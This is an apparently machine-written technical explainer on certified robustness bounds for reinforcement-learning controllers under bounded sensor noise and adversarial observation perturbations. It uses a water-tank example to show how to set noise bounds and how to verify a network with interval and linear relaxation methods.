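# Certified robustness bounds for reinforcement-learning policies under bounded observation noise

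## What a robustness certificate says about a learned controller

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions in a plant, or more often in a simulation of one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the total reward. That rule is the policy, and today it is usually a neural network. The policy chooses every action from sensor readings, which always contain some error. Even small errors can matter, because a network's output may change abruptly between two inputs that an engineer would regard as the same. A robustness certificate is a proved statement that, for every error up to a given size, whether from a drifting gauge or from deliberate tampering, the policy's action stays the same or its total reward stays above a given level.

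### The control loop

Take a water tank with an inlet valve. Its true state is the water level and the outflow. Once a minute the policy receives a reading of both, the observation, and picks an action: open the valve or shut it. The plant responds, and the policy earns a reward of 1 if the true level is then inside a safe band and 0 if it is not. A run has 60 such decisions, and this number is the horizon, H. The total reward of the run is its return, which here counts the minutes that ended with the level in the band. (Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1 at each step. The tank does without.)

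One common way to train such a policy is deep Q-learning. The network takes an observation and outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return from taking that action now. Suppose that early in training it estimates 52 for opening the valve and 47 for shutting it. The policy picks the action with the larger value, so the valve opens. That minute earns a reward of 1, and the network's best Q-value in the next state is 49. Opening was therefore worth about 1 + 49 = 50, so the estimate of 52 was too high by 2. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squares of such errors over many recorded steps. Other methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly and suit continuous actions such as motor torques. In their plain form, neither kind of training compares the outputs at neighbouring readings, so those readings can produce opposite actions.

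### A wrong reading and a changed plant

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the problem in a way that much later work shares. At each step, the policy receives a state from a permitted set of neighbours of the plant's true state and chooses its action based on the state it receives. The difference between the two states is the perturbation. The plant's next state depends on that action and the true state. In their example, a GPS error does not move a car, which hits a wall only because the policy steered for the wrong position.

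An observation error, such as a tank gauge that reads low, does not change the water level itself, but it can cause harm by making the controller open a valve that should stay shut. A leak makes the water behave in a way the training never included, even if the readings are perfect. Robust Markov decision processes, an older body of theory, address such changes. A certificate against observation perturbations does not cover leaks, stuck valves or worn pumps, however large its certified radius.

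Neural networks are not the only source of this weakness. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which a more accurate network would not help, because the policy that is optimal on true readings earns no reward once an adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

A certificate has to specify a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation. Suppose the tank's two readings each run on a scale from 0 to 1 (the next section covers converting real units), and that the level reads 0.03 too low and the outflow 0.04 too high. The l-infinity norm is the largest component, 0.04. The l2 norm is the root of the summed squares, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. A per-step bound, ε, caps the perturbation at each decision. A run budget, B, caps the l2 size of all the perturbations in a run combined, so an attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation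 in a few decisive minutes. The certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds, and it means little without the norm and the kind of bound it refers to.

In operation, the controller has access only to the reading, not the true state. If the noise is at most ε, the true state lies within ε of the reading, so a proof that covers every point within ε of the reading also covers the true state.

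### Three guarantees

Published certificates for policies differ in what they hold fixed, and the word "robust" in an abstract can stand for any of the following.

| Certificate | What holds under every permitted perturbation | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The policy chooses the same action | The valve opens, as it would on a true reading |
| Value | The network's Q-value for an action stays above a floor | The estimate for opening is at least 44 |
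| Return | The expected total reward of a run stays above a floor | On average, at least 48 of the 60 minutes end in the band |

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the action certificate at a given state as the largest perturbation size within which the policy's choice never changes. The certificate doesn't measure whether that choice is correct. If a policy wrongly opens a valve on the true reading, the certificate guarantees that it will also open the valve on any perturbed reading within that size.

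A value certificate can also be used to choose actions. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) compute a lower bound on each action's value over all the true states that the reading allows, then take the action with the highest bound. On the tank, opening the valve may have the higher value at the reading itself, 52 against 47, but the lower bound of the two, 44 against 46. Their controller would shut the valve. Both bounds apply to the network's estimates, and Everett and colleagues assume that training found the correct values. They also report where this assumption fails. In a simulation of a vehicle that must pass another moving agent, too large an ε made the vehicle so cautious that it ran away and never reached its goal. They attribute part of the lost reward at large ε to cautious actions that carry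 the vehicle into situations far from its training data, where the network's estimates are poor.

The return certificate removes both dependencies. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) seek a lower bound on the expected total reward that holds for every sequence of perturbations within the run budget.

- Beyond an action certificate, it gives a floor under performance that still holds when some of the actions change.
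- Beyond a value certificate, it gives a floor under the reward that the policy actually collects, whatever the network estimated.

If observation noise changes none of the actions in a run, the return does not change either, so certifying every action also guarantees the return. But Kumar and colleagues point out that this argument fails if even one step is uncertified, and the resulting bound becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. Requiring the action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary at many steps. In the video game Pong, where a paddle must hit a ball, the paddle's movements hardly matter while the ball is travelling away from it.

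Return certificates usually give a floor on the average return over runs. An average of 48 minutes on the tank could mean that four runs in five score a perfect 60 and the fifth scores 0, which an operator would not call safe. Wu and colleagues therefore also derive floors for percentiles of the return and, by searching over possible action changes, an absolute floor. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the plain average with an exponential utility, which is lower for policies whose returns vary widely.

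The other limit is that the certificate may not cover the policy that is deployed. Many certificates rely on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each observation, and they hold only for the policy with that noise included. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing cut the success rate without attacks to about 65% for every policy it compared. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate, and uses the certificate for the smoothed policy as a check on smoothness.

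### Why surviving attacks is not enough

Instead of proving a bound, one can attack the policy and measure how far its score falls. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They held the l-infinity bound at 0.15 throughout and averaged over 50 runs. An ordinary PPO policy scored 5,687 with true readings and 5,261 under random noise, so a test with random noise alone would have made it look robust. The strongest earlier attack lowered the score to 268. When the team trained a second network to choose damaging perturbations, the score fell to −872 and the robot moved in the wrong direction.

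A policy that the same group had trained specifically for robustness also did worse against the learned attacker, scoring 2,511, compared with 4,662 and 3,412 under two of the group's 2020 attacks. All three tests permitted the same perturbations, so the lower score came from a better search for harmful ones. The learned attacker only approximates the worst case, so the policy's worst-case score may be lower still.

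An attack gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case performance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the best attack on the tank leaves 55 minutes in the band and the certificate guarantees 48, the true worst-case average lies between 48 and 55, and neither method alone can narrow that range further. Certified radii can also be conservative. A policy with a certified radius of 0.03 may in fact keep the same action under every perturbation up to 0.08, because the calculation relies on conservative approximations. Kumar and colleagues found that their attack on smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed for, and they could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak. They do prove that their bound is the best possible without further assumptions about the plant, by constructing a task and a policy that attain it. The true worst case for a given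 tank may be much milder than in that constructed case, but certifying a tighter bound requires knowledge of the tank.

### Certain, or certain with 95% confidence

Some certificates are deterministic. Interval methods pass lower and upper limits on the readings through the network, and if the arithmetic is right, the conclusion holds without exception. Smoothing certificates depend on averages over random noise, estimated from samples, so they come with a confidence level. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per task and report their lower bounds at 95% confidence; Li and colleagues use 99%.

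The 95% confidence level means that if one repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh runs, at most one in twenty of the floors would be too high. A valid floor holds against every perturbation within the budget, not just 95% of them, even when an adaptive attacker chooses each one after watching the run so far. More runs reduce the allowance for sampling error. For tasks with graded scores, the inequality that Kumar and colleagues use puts a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/2m) on the share of runs that fall below any given return, where m is the number of runs. That is about 14 percentage points for 100 runs and 1.4 for 10,000. I would worry much less about 95% confidence with a small margin than about a deterministic proof of the wrong quantity, such as the Q-values of a badly trained network.

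### Where the methods came from

The techniques come from image classification. In 2018 and 2019, researchers developed ways to prove that no small change to an image's pixels could alter its label. Some bounded the network's output layer by layer, while others, notably Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), added Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) applied a layer-by-layer method to Q-networks, the first certification of a deep reinforcement-learning policy. The method had to allow each reading its own error bound, because positions and velocities do not share a scale as pixels do. It also needed a rule for choosing actions, because a controller must act at every step and cannot just flag a doubtful output as a classifier can. Kumar's and Wu's groups followed with return certificates in 2021.

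Research from 2025 and 2026 extends each of these approaches. For smoothing, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train policies for a larger certified radius and report up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods. Li and colleagues find that training a policy to avoid risk also generally raises its certified lower bound, but that too much caution lowers it again. For interval methods, *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) bounds the Q-values of a policy for radio communication under jamming, and *BernBRS* (2026) trains a controller with 17 inputs and 6 continuous actions so that its action interval stays narrow. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) applies a general-purpose neural network verifier to control problems.

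Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) address the inverse problem in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. The designer sets the lowest acceptable performance, and their algorithm searches for the largest deviation in the sensor model under which the policy still meets that standard. The work is aimed at calibration drift and sensor degradation. It measures deviation as a change in the probabilities of the sensor readings, whereas the certificates above measure the size of a single error. The method needs a finite model of the plant and has handled models with tens of thousands of states.

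## Setting the noise bound from sensor data

In most certification work, the engineer fixes the noise bound first, which is the reverse of Kraske and colleagues' approach. Fixing the bound means deciding which inputs can be wrong, by how much, in which norm, and whether the limit applies to each reading or to the whole run.

From here on, the worked example is a tank with real instruments. Water flows in at a rate the policy does not control. Every 10 seconds, the policy reads two sensors and turns a drain pump on or off. As before, it earns a reward when the true water level is inside a safe band.

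| Sensor | Range | Largest error | Error as a share of the range (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0–10 m | ±0.05 m | 0.005 |
| Inflow | 0–100 m³/h | ±1 m³/h | 0.01 |

### Which inputs can be wrong

A network's input often includes values that no sensor measures. In the vehicle simulation of Everett and colleagues, the policy receives its own goal, the sizes of both agents, and the other agent's position and velocity. They allowed errors only in the two position coordinates. Their method takes a vector ε with one entry per input, where zero means that the input is exact. On the tank, the target level and the last pump command come from the controller itself, so their entries are zero. Leaving a real sensor out of the vector also sets its entry to zero, which treats its readings as exact.

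Some policies read the last several observations instead of only the newest. Kumar and colleagues gave theirs five at a time on CartPole, a standard test in which a cart must keep a pole upright. In their threat model, the attacker can alter each observation only once, when it arrives, and the altered version stays in the controller's memory. They reason that an attacker may reach the sensor without reaching the memory. Under this assumption, a tank policy that reads five pairs of readings has ten inputs, but only two new errors enter at each decision. If the attacker could also rewrite the memory, all ten inputs could change every 10 seconds, and a proof that assumes the memory is safe would not apply.

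### By how much

Some instruments have official error limits. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) drafts model regulations for measuring devices, and its *Automatic level gauges for measuring the level of liquid* (2008) sets the largest permitted error of a storage-tank gauge at 1 mm before installation and 4 mm after it. Both limits apply only under rated operating conditions, which include humidity of up to 93% and the liquid temperatures, pressures and densities that the manufacturer specifies. These gauges are used to measure how much liquid a tank has received or delivered. The example's ±50 mm is more than twelve times the 4 mm limit, which might suit a cheap sensor that only has to control a pump.

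A total like ±50 mm is a sum of several errors. For example, the datasheet accuracy might be 10 mm, the error in the calibration reference 5 mm, and the surface movement from waves 10 mm. The rest is drift, the slow change of a sensor between calibrations. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a transmitter whose vendor specifies drift of 0.25% of span per six months, but which is calibrated only every 24 months. On a 10 m span, the specified drift over six months is 25 mm, which brings the total to 50 mm.

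The NRC's staff and outside parties had long discussed how to extend a six-month drift figure to 24 months. Linear extrapolation multiplies the figure by four. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares multiplies it by √4, or 2, but this is right only if each half-year's drift is independent of the others; a transmitter that drifts the same way for two years follows the linear rule.

| Level error, mm | Calibrated every 6 months | Every 24 months, independent drift | Every 24 months, steady drift |
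|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reference and waves | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Drift | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| ε | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.0125 |

The example therefore depends on calibrating the level sensor every six months. If the plant skips three calibrations, the level error can grow to two and a half times the bound while the certificate on file stays the same.

The table adds the errors directly. Combining the four terms in the first column by root-sum-square would give only 29 mm. That is a fair estimate of the typical spread if the errors are random and independent, but all four can still reach their limits at the same time. The industry standard that the NRC endorses permits direct addition for terms that are dependent, not random or not normally distributed. For random terms, it specifies an interval that contains the error with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. If there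 are too few data to establish this interval, engineers must set a bounding value and document its basis.

A 95% interval is a sensible basis for an alarm setting, but if it sets ε in a worst-case proof, up to one error in twenty may fall outside the range the proof covers.

The same standard warns that "conservative" means large for a total error allowance but small for the pass mark of a calibration check, because a large pass mark could let a failing instrument pass. For the tank, the engineer would certify for 50 mm, but a technician who found more than 25 mm of drift at the six-month check should treat the gauge as faulty and the noise bound as doubtful.

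### Into the network's units

The software divides each reading by a scale factor before passing it to the network, so the engineer must divide the error by the same factor. If that factor is the range, the level error is 0.05/10 = 0.005 and the inflow error is 1/100 = 0.01. Subtracting a constant does not affect the error, because it shifts the true and measured values equally.

Many training programs instead divide by the standard deviation of the readings in the training data. If the level varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 m, the same 0.05 m error becomes 0.0625. A certified radius of 0.03 then corresponds to a level error of 0.024 m, compared with 0.3 m if the readings were divided by the range. Judging a certificate therefore requires the scaling constants as well as the radius.

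Datasheets also differ in whether they give error as a percentage of span or of reading. For the inflow sensor, 1% of span is 1 m³/h at every flow, while 1% of reading is 1 m³/h at full flow and 0.2 m³/h at 20 m³/h. A single fixed ε has to be set to the largest error in the operating range.

Using one ε for both sensors either allows for more error than one sensor has or leaves out some of the other's. At 0.01, the proof must allow for a level error of 0.10 m, twice the real one. At 0.005, it omits half of the inflow error. Everett and colleagues introduced their vector of bounds for this reason, although their CartPole test applies one number to the cart's position and speed and to the pole's angle and rate of turn. The largest attack they discuss there, 0.075, shifts the reported pole angle by 4.3 degrees (CartPole measures angles in radians), and a run ends when the real tilt reaches 12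 degrees. This attack cut the average score from 200 to 105, but that result doesn't show which of the four sensors most needs improvement.

### Which norm

Each of the tank's two sensors can be at its error limit regardless of the other's error, so the possible errors fill a rectangle. An l-infinity bound with a separate ε for each sensor describes this rectangle exactly.

Smoothing certificates usually use the l2 norm, which describes a disc. To cover the rectangle, the disc must reach the corners, where both sensor errors are at their limits, so it needs a radius of √(0.005² + 0.01²) = 0.0112. This disc has almost twice the area of the rectangle and includes level errors of up to 0.112 m, more than double what the gauge produces, so the policy has to tolerate larger errors than it would meet in the plant.

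Dividing each reading by its own ε before measuring the distance reduces the waste. The rectangle becomes a square whose corners are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the center, and a disc of that radius allows level errors of only 0.071 m. Everett and colleagues include this division in their definition, which permits a perturbation if the norm of (error ÷ ε), taken entry by entry, is at most 1. With the l2 norm, a limit of 1 excludes the corners, so an engineer who wants to cover both sensors at their limits must raise it to 1.41.

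The gap between the two norms widens with the number of inputs. If each of d inputs is off by ε, the l2 size of the error is ε√d. The image policies of Kumar and colleagues take frames of 84×84 grey pixels as input. An error of one grey level in 255 on every pixel, which no viewer would notice, has an l2 size of 84/255 = 0.33. On the tank, an l2 error of 0.33 could be a level reading off by 3.3 m. Certified radii from image tasks therefore cannot be compared directly with those from plants with a few sensors.

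Some sensor faults can't be described well by any norm. If a camera error moves a single white pixel by one position on a black background, two pixels change completely and the l2 size is 1.41, four times that of the invisible change to the whole frame. For Pong, Everett and colleagues let the attacker shift the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels instead of using a norm. Their controller evaluated the network at every position from which the ball could have been shifted, and there were few enough of these to compute the worst case exactly.

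### Per reading or per run

Li and colleagues group sensor noise with external interference as reasons a policy may see the wrong state. These sources need different bounds, and the two main threat models differ in the same way.

Wu and colleagues allow an l2 error of up to the same ε at every step. They assume an attacker who knows the policy and perturbs every observation. This per-step bound suits instrument error, which is always present and has no fixed total across steps.

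Kumar and colleagues instead set a budget B for the whole run. If ε₁, ε₂, … are the perturbations at successive steps, √(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) must not exceed B. To test their policies, they wrote an attack that saves this budget by perturbing an observation only if this can provoke an action with a Q-value well below that of the best action. On the tank, such an attacker would wait until the level was close to the edge of the safe band. The guarantee also covers the errors of a drifting gauge if they fit within B, because an attacker could have chosen the same sequence of errors.

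Whether they fit depends on the length of the run. Take 60 decisions, or ten minutes.

- With B = 0.0112, the budget covers one reading with both sensors at their limits and 59 perfect ones. Spread evenly, it covers a constant offset of only 6.5 mm in level and 0.13 m³/h in inflow.
- To cover both sensors at their limits throughout, B has to be 0.0112 × √60 = 0.087, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps. But this budget also permits a single level reading that is wrong by 0.87 m, and the certified return has to allow for it.

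For this reason, a run budget describes ordinary sensor error poorly. It fits a short burst of interference or an attacker who must avoid detection.

A per-step bound is also wider than drift requires. Besides a gauge that reads 50 mm low all day, it covers one that jumps between 50 mm low and 50 mm high every 10 seconds, which drift does not cause. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates perturbations chosen at each step from those fixed for a whole episode, and a calibration offset is fixed. *TCRL* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where each perturbation stays within a per-step norm bound but is coupled to the others over time. It trains a policy to withstand such sequences but does not certify the policy. The per-step bound remains the safe choice for drift, but it gives a more pessimistic result.

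### Errors that exceed the bound

Many datasheets describe noise by a standard deviation, but Gaussian noise has no maximum, so Everett and colleagues point out that full protection against it would need an infinite ε. They suggest using twice the standard deviation, which gives 95% confidence for a single reading. Suppose the tank's bounds of ±0.05 m and ±1 m³/h are each two standard deviations. A run of 60 decisions uses 120 readings, and if their errors are independent, all 120 stay within bounds in only 0.4% of runs. Keeping 95% of runs entirely within bounds requires about 3.5 standard deviations, which raises the bound on the level error to 0.088 m and its ε to 0.0088.

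Assuming that errors are independent is a poor choice when drift dominates, and it can make test results look better than they should. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 25 mm, their average over a run of 60 readings has a standard deviation of only about 3 mm, whereas averaging doesn't reduce a constant drift of 25 mm at all. An engineer who simulates the tank with fresh random noise at each step never tests the constant offset that the real gauge is likely to have.

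The ε that gives the best score in simulation can also be too small for a useful certificate. Random errors do less harm than deliberate ones on CartPole, as they did with the Ant robot. In Everett and colleagues' test, the ordinary policy scored 145 points under uniform noise of up to 0.5 on every input, but only 105 under a deliberate error of 0.075. Because uniform noise did less harm, the ε that gave their cautious controller the most reward under it was smaller than the noise itself. That ε is reasonable for performance, but a certificate at that value does not cover the larger errors, which the sensor will certainly produce.

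Tampering is the hardest case, because the error limits in a sensor's datasheet don't apply to values an intruder has changed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists*, described an oil and gas company where someone manipulated an automated tank gauge and set off false alarms, and a water facility where someone tampered with pressure values and degraded the service. An intruder who controls a level gauge can report that an empty tank is full, which is a normalised error of 1, or 200 times the bound.

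A certificate can cover tampering only if something outside the policy limits the error, such as a second gauge on a separate line. Two healthy gauges, each within 0.05 m of the truth, can differ by up to 0.10 m, so the plant can reject any pair that differs by more. An intruder who controls only the first gauge can then report a level up to 0.10 m from the second, which may be 0.05 m off in the same direction. The largest error that passes the check is therefore 0.15 m, and the engineer has to certify the policy for an ε of 0.015 on the level reading, three times the value for ordinary sensor noise.

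## Bounding the network's output with intervals

With the noise bound set at 0.005 for the level and 0.01 for the inflow, certifying a single action means showing that the network alone gives the same pump command for every pair of readings in the resulting rectangle. Testing individual points cannot prove this, because the rectangle contains infinitely many and an attacker needs only one that changes the command. The methods below calculate limits on the network's output that hold over the whole rectangle.

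A network with two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Let x₁ be the level reading and x₂ the inflow reading, each as a share of its range, and suppose they stand at 0.60 and 0.50 (6 m and 50 m³/h). The hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.4)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns a negative number into zero and leaves a positive one alone. The Q-value is h₂ for "pump on" and 5h₁ + 0.49 for "pump off", on a scale where 1 is a perfect run. The pump runs when the first is larger, which means that the margin, h₂ − 5h₁ − 0.49, is above zero. At the reading itself, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.70 and the margin is 0.21.

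### Plain intervals

Interval bound propagation tracks a range for every value the network computes, stored as a centre and a radius. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs have centre c and radius r, the outputs have centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The radius uses absolute values because each input can err in either direction, so in the worst case the errors add up. For the first hidden unit, the radius is 4 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

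| Before the ReLU | Centre | Radius | Range | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.04 | h₁: 0 to 0.04 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.72 | h₂: 0.68 to 0.72 |

A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the new range. The last layer is linear again. Its output is lowest when h₂ is smallest and h₁ is largest, at 0.68 − 5 × 0.04 − 0.49 = −0.01, and highest in the opposite case, at 0.72 − 0.49 = 0.23. This range includes negative margins, so plain intervals do not certify the action.

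The interval bounds fail on the combination h₁ = 0.04 and h₂ = 0.68, which no pair of readings can produce. h₂ is 0.68 only when both readings are at their lower limits, where h₁ is 0, and h₁ is 0.04 only when the level reads high and the inflow low, where h₂ is 0.70. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent although they share the same inputs, and the resulting loss of precision can build up from layer to layer in a deep network.

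Interval bound propagation is still used because it takes little computation, needing two numbers per unit where an ordinary evaluation needs one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bound can be quite weak for a general network, but showed that a network trained with the bound can adapt to make it tight. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the best training methods for certifiable networks still rely on interval bound propagation.

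### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation avoids the impossible combination by keeping the readings as variables until the last step. It uses the ranges in the table to sort the hidden units into three kinds. A unit whose range before the ReLU is entirely positive is active, and the ReLU passes its value on unchanged. If the range is entirely negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. Both kinds are exactly linear, so only an undecided unit, whose range includes zero, needs an approximation.

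Suppose an undecided unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive). Fast-Lin, a method from 2018, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l):

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

On the tank, h₂ is active and h₁ is undecided, with l = −0.04 and u = 0.04, so the slope is 0.5. The margin subtracts h₁, so its lowest value depends on the upper line, h₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.02. Substituting this line and the formulas for both units gives

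margin ≥ (2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 5 × [0.5 × (4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.4) + 0.02] − 0.49 = −8x₁ + 6x₂ + 1.91

At the reading, the right-hand side is 0.11. The errors can lower it by at most 8 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the margin is at least 0.01 everywhere in the rectangle and the pump stays on. The proof succeeds because part of the level's effect on h₂ now cancels against its effect on h₁ before any worst case is taken.

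For a network of any depth, Everett and colleagues repeat this substitution from the last layer back to the first. They choose the upper or lower line at each undecided unit according to the sign of its weight in the output. The result is a linear function of the reading, with a coefficient vector A and a constant Γ, and its minimum over all permitted errors has a closed form:

lowest value = A·s − ‖ε ⊙ A‖_q + Γ

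Here s is the reading, ε ⊙ A multiplies each coefficient by the error bound of its input, and q depends on the norm used to bound the noise. For l-infinity, q is 1, and the q-norm is the sum used above, 0.04 + 0.06. For l2, q is 2, and the q-norm is the square root of the sum of squares, 0.072, which would raise the floor to 0.038. But the l2 error set is smaller and leaves out the corners of the rectangle, and the worst readings are at a corner.

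Fast-Lin's lower line is sometimes looser than necessary. For h₁ it goes down to −0.02, although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. With this line, the lower bound on the Q-value for "pump off" is 0.39, while the true minimum is 0.49. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, can choose a different slope for the lower line, and a slope of zero raises the bound to 0.49 here. Later versions use gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best final bound.

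The coefficient of −8 means that a higher level reading reduces this lower bound on the margin for running a drain pump. In the part of the rectangle where h₁ is positive, the margin itself falls by 18 for each unit of level. A higher level should strengthen the case for draining, so a plant engineer would want to know why the network learned the opposite. The certificate is still valid because it only concerns whether the command changes.

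### Exact checks

When a bound falls below zero, either some permitted reading changes the action or the approximation was too loose. An exact method can determine which by splitting the problem at the undecided unit. If h₁ is active, the margin is −18x₁ + 11x₂ + 5.51, which is at least 0.01 in the rectangle. If h₁ is inactive, the margin is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.49, which is at least 0.19. The true minimum is therefore 0.01, which occurs at a level reading of 0.605 and an inflow reading of 0.49. The linear relaxation was already exact in this case, but it usually isn't when many units are undecided.

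The other way to split is to cut up the range of readings. Plain intervals failed on the whole rectangle, but they succeed on three pieces of it:

| Level reading | Smallest h₂ | Largest h₁ | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5950 to 0.6000 | 0.680 | 0.02 | 0.090 |
| 0.6000 to 0.6025 | 0.690 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| 0.6025 to 0.6050 | 0.695 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

Both are forms of branch and bound, which bounds the output, stops wherever the bound is tight enough to settle the question, and splits the remaining cases again. A mixed-integer program does the same through a general-purpose solver. It gives each undecided unit a variable δ that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the last two constraints reduce to the upper line of the linear relaxation.

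With k undecided units, there are up to 2^k combinations to check. Deciding such properties exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In practice, good bounds rule out most combinations early, and small sensor errors leave few units undecided.

Exact checks also show where certification is impossible. If both error limits on the tank grew by 5%, the worst margin would reach zero. If only the level error limit grew, to 0.0075, the worst margin would be −0.035, and a combination of readings within the error limits would switch the pump off. That limit applies to a gauge calibrated every 24 months with independent drift.

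The same happens when the level rises. With the inflow at 0.50, the network switches the pump off at a level reading of 0.612. Within about 0.011 of that point, or 0.11 m of water, some permitted error changes the command, so no method can certify the action there. Every policy that chooses between two actions has such a zone around its switching point. The zone's width depends on the sensor error and on how steeply the margin changes.

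### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, best shows what exact methods can do. The organizers run every tool on machines of equal cost, and each benchmark's proposer sets the time limit for each problem. A tool scores by proving a property or finding an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

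Several benchmarks consist of controllers or closely related networks.

| Benchmark | Size and inputs | Solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 300 hidden units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve, safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 weights, 2–6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 weights, 6 inputs | 80 of 80 |

ACAS Xu resembles the tank policy most closely because its network scores five possible turns and the aircraft receives the one with the best score. Verifying one of its properties originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

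Splitting the input range accounted for much of the difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, used CROWN bounds without splitting and proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Agate, an early prototype, used plain intervals but split the input range, and proved 85. (Agate finished last overall because a bug corrupted its counterexamples.) With only five inputs, splitting the range can help more than computing a better bound over the whole range. The same should hold for the tank, which has two inputs.

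Small networks can still be hard to verify, however. LSNC-ReLU has the fewest weights of the three, yet only two tools solved all of it, and the others proved none of its 68 true properties. These problems combine the controller with a model of the vehicle and cover a wide region of states, whereas an action certificate covers only a small neighbourhood of one reading. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team described a new technique for discarding parts of the search, which more than halved the running time on such stability proofs.

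Networks that take images as input are harder to verify. The best tools solved 80% of the problems for CIFAR-100 classifiers, 89% for TinyImageNet classifiers, and 63% in a set chosen to be difficult. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets excluded images that a basic CROWN bound could already verify, so the first two rates understate how well the tools do on an average image.

Exact checks are therefore realistic for a controller with a handful of sensors and up to a few hundred hidden units. The CartPole network of Everett and colleagues has two layers of four units, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to check one by one. Their collision-avoidance network has 128 hidden units, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. But for a policy that plays from video frames, an engineer cannot count on an exact answer at every step.

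Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Rounding is one source of error, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with limited precision. A result very close to zero can therefore depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues allow for differences of up to 0.0001 in the output when they check counterexamples. The tank's margin of 0.01 is 100 times that tolerance, but a certified margin of 0.00001 would be suspect.

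The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without an incorrect answer, and its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would matter more than who or what wrote the verifier. Until then, running a second, independently written tool is an easy precaution.

### Checking that the best action stays best

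The example above shows the simplest use of these bounds. Zhang and colleagues take the action with the highest Q-value at the current observation and check whether its Q-value stays above that of each alternative under every permitted perturbation. This requires bounding one margin per alternative, so one for an on/off pump and five for a game with six actions.

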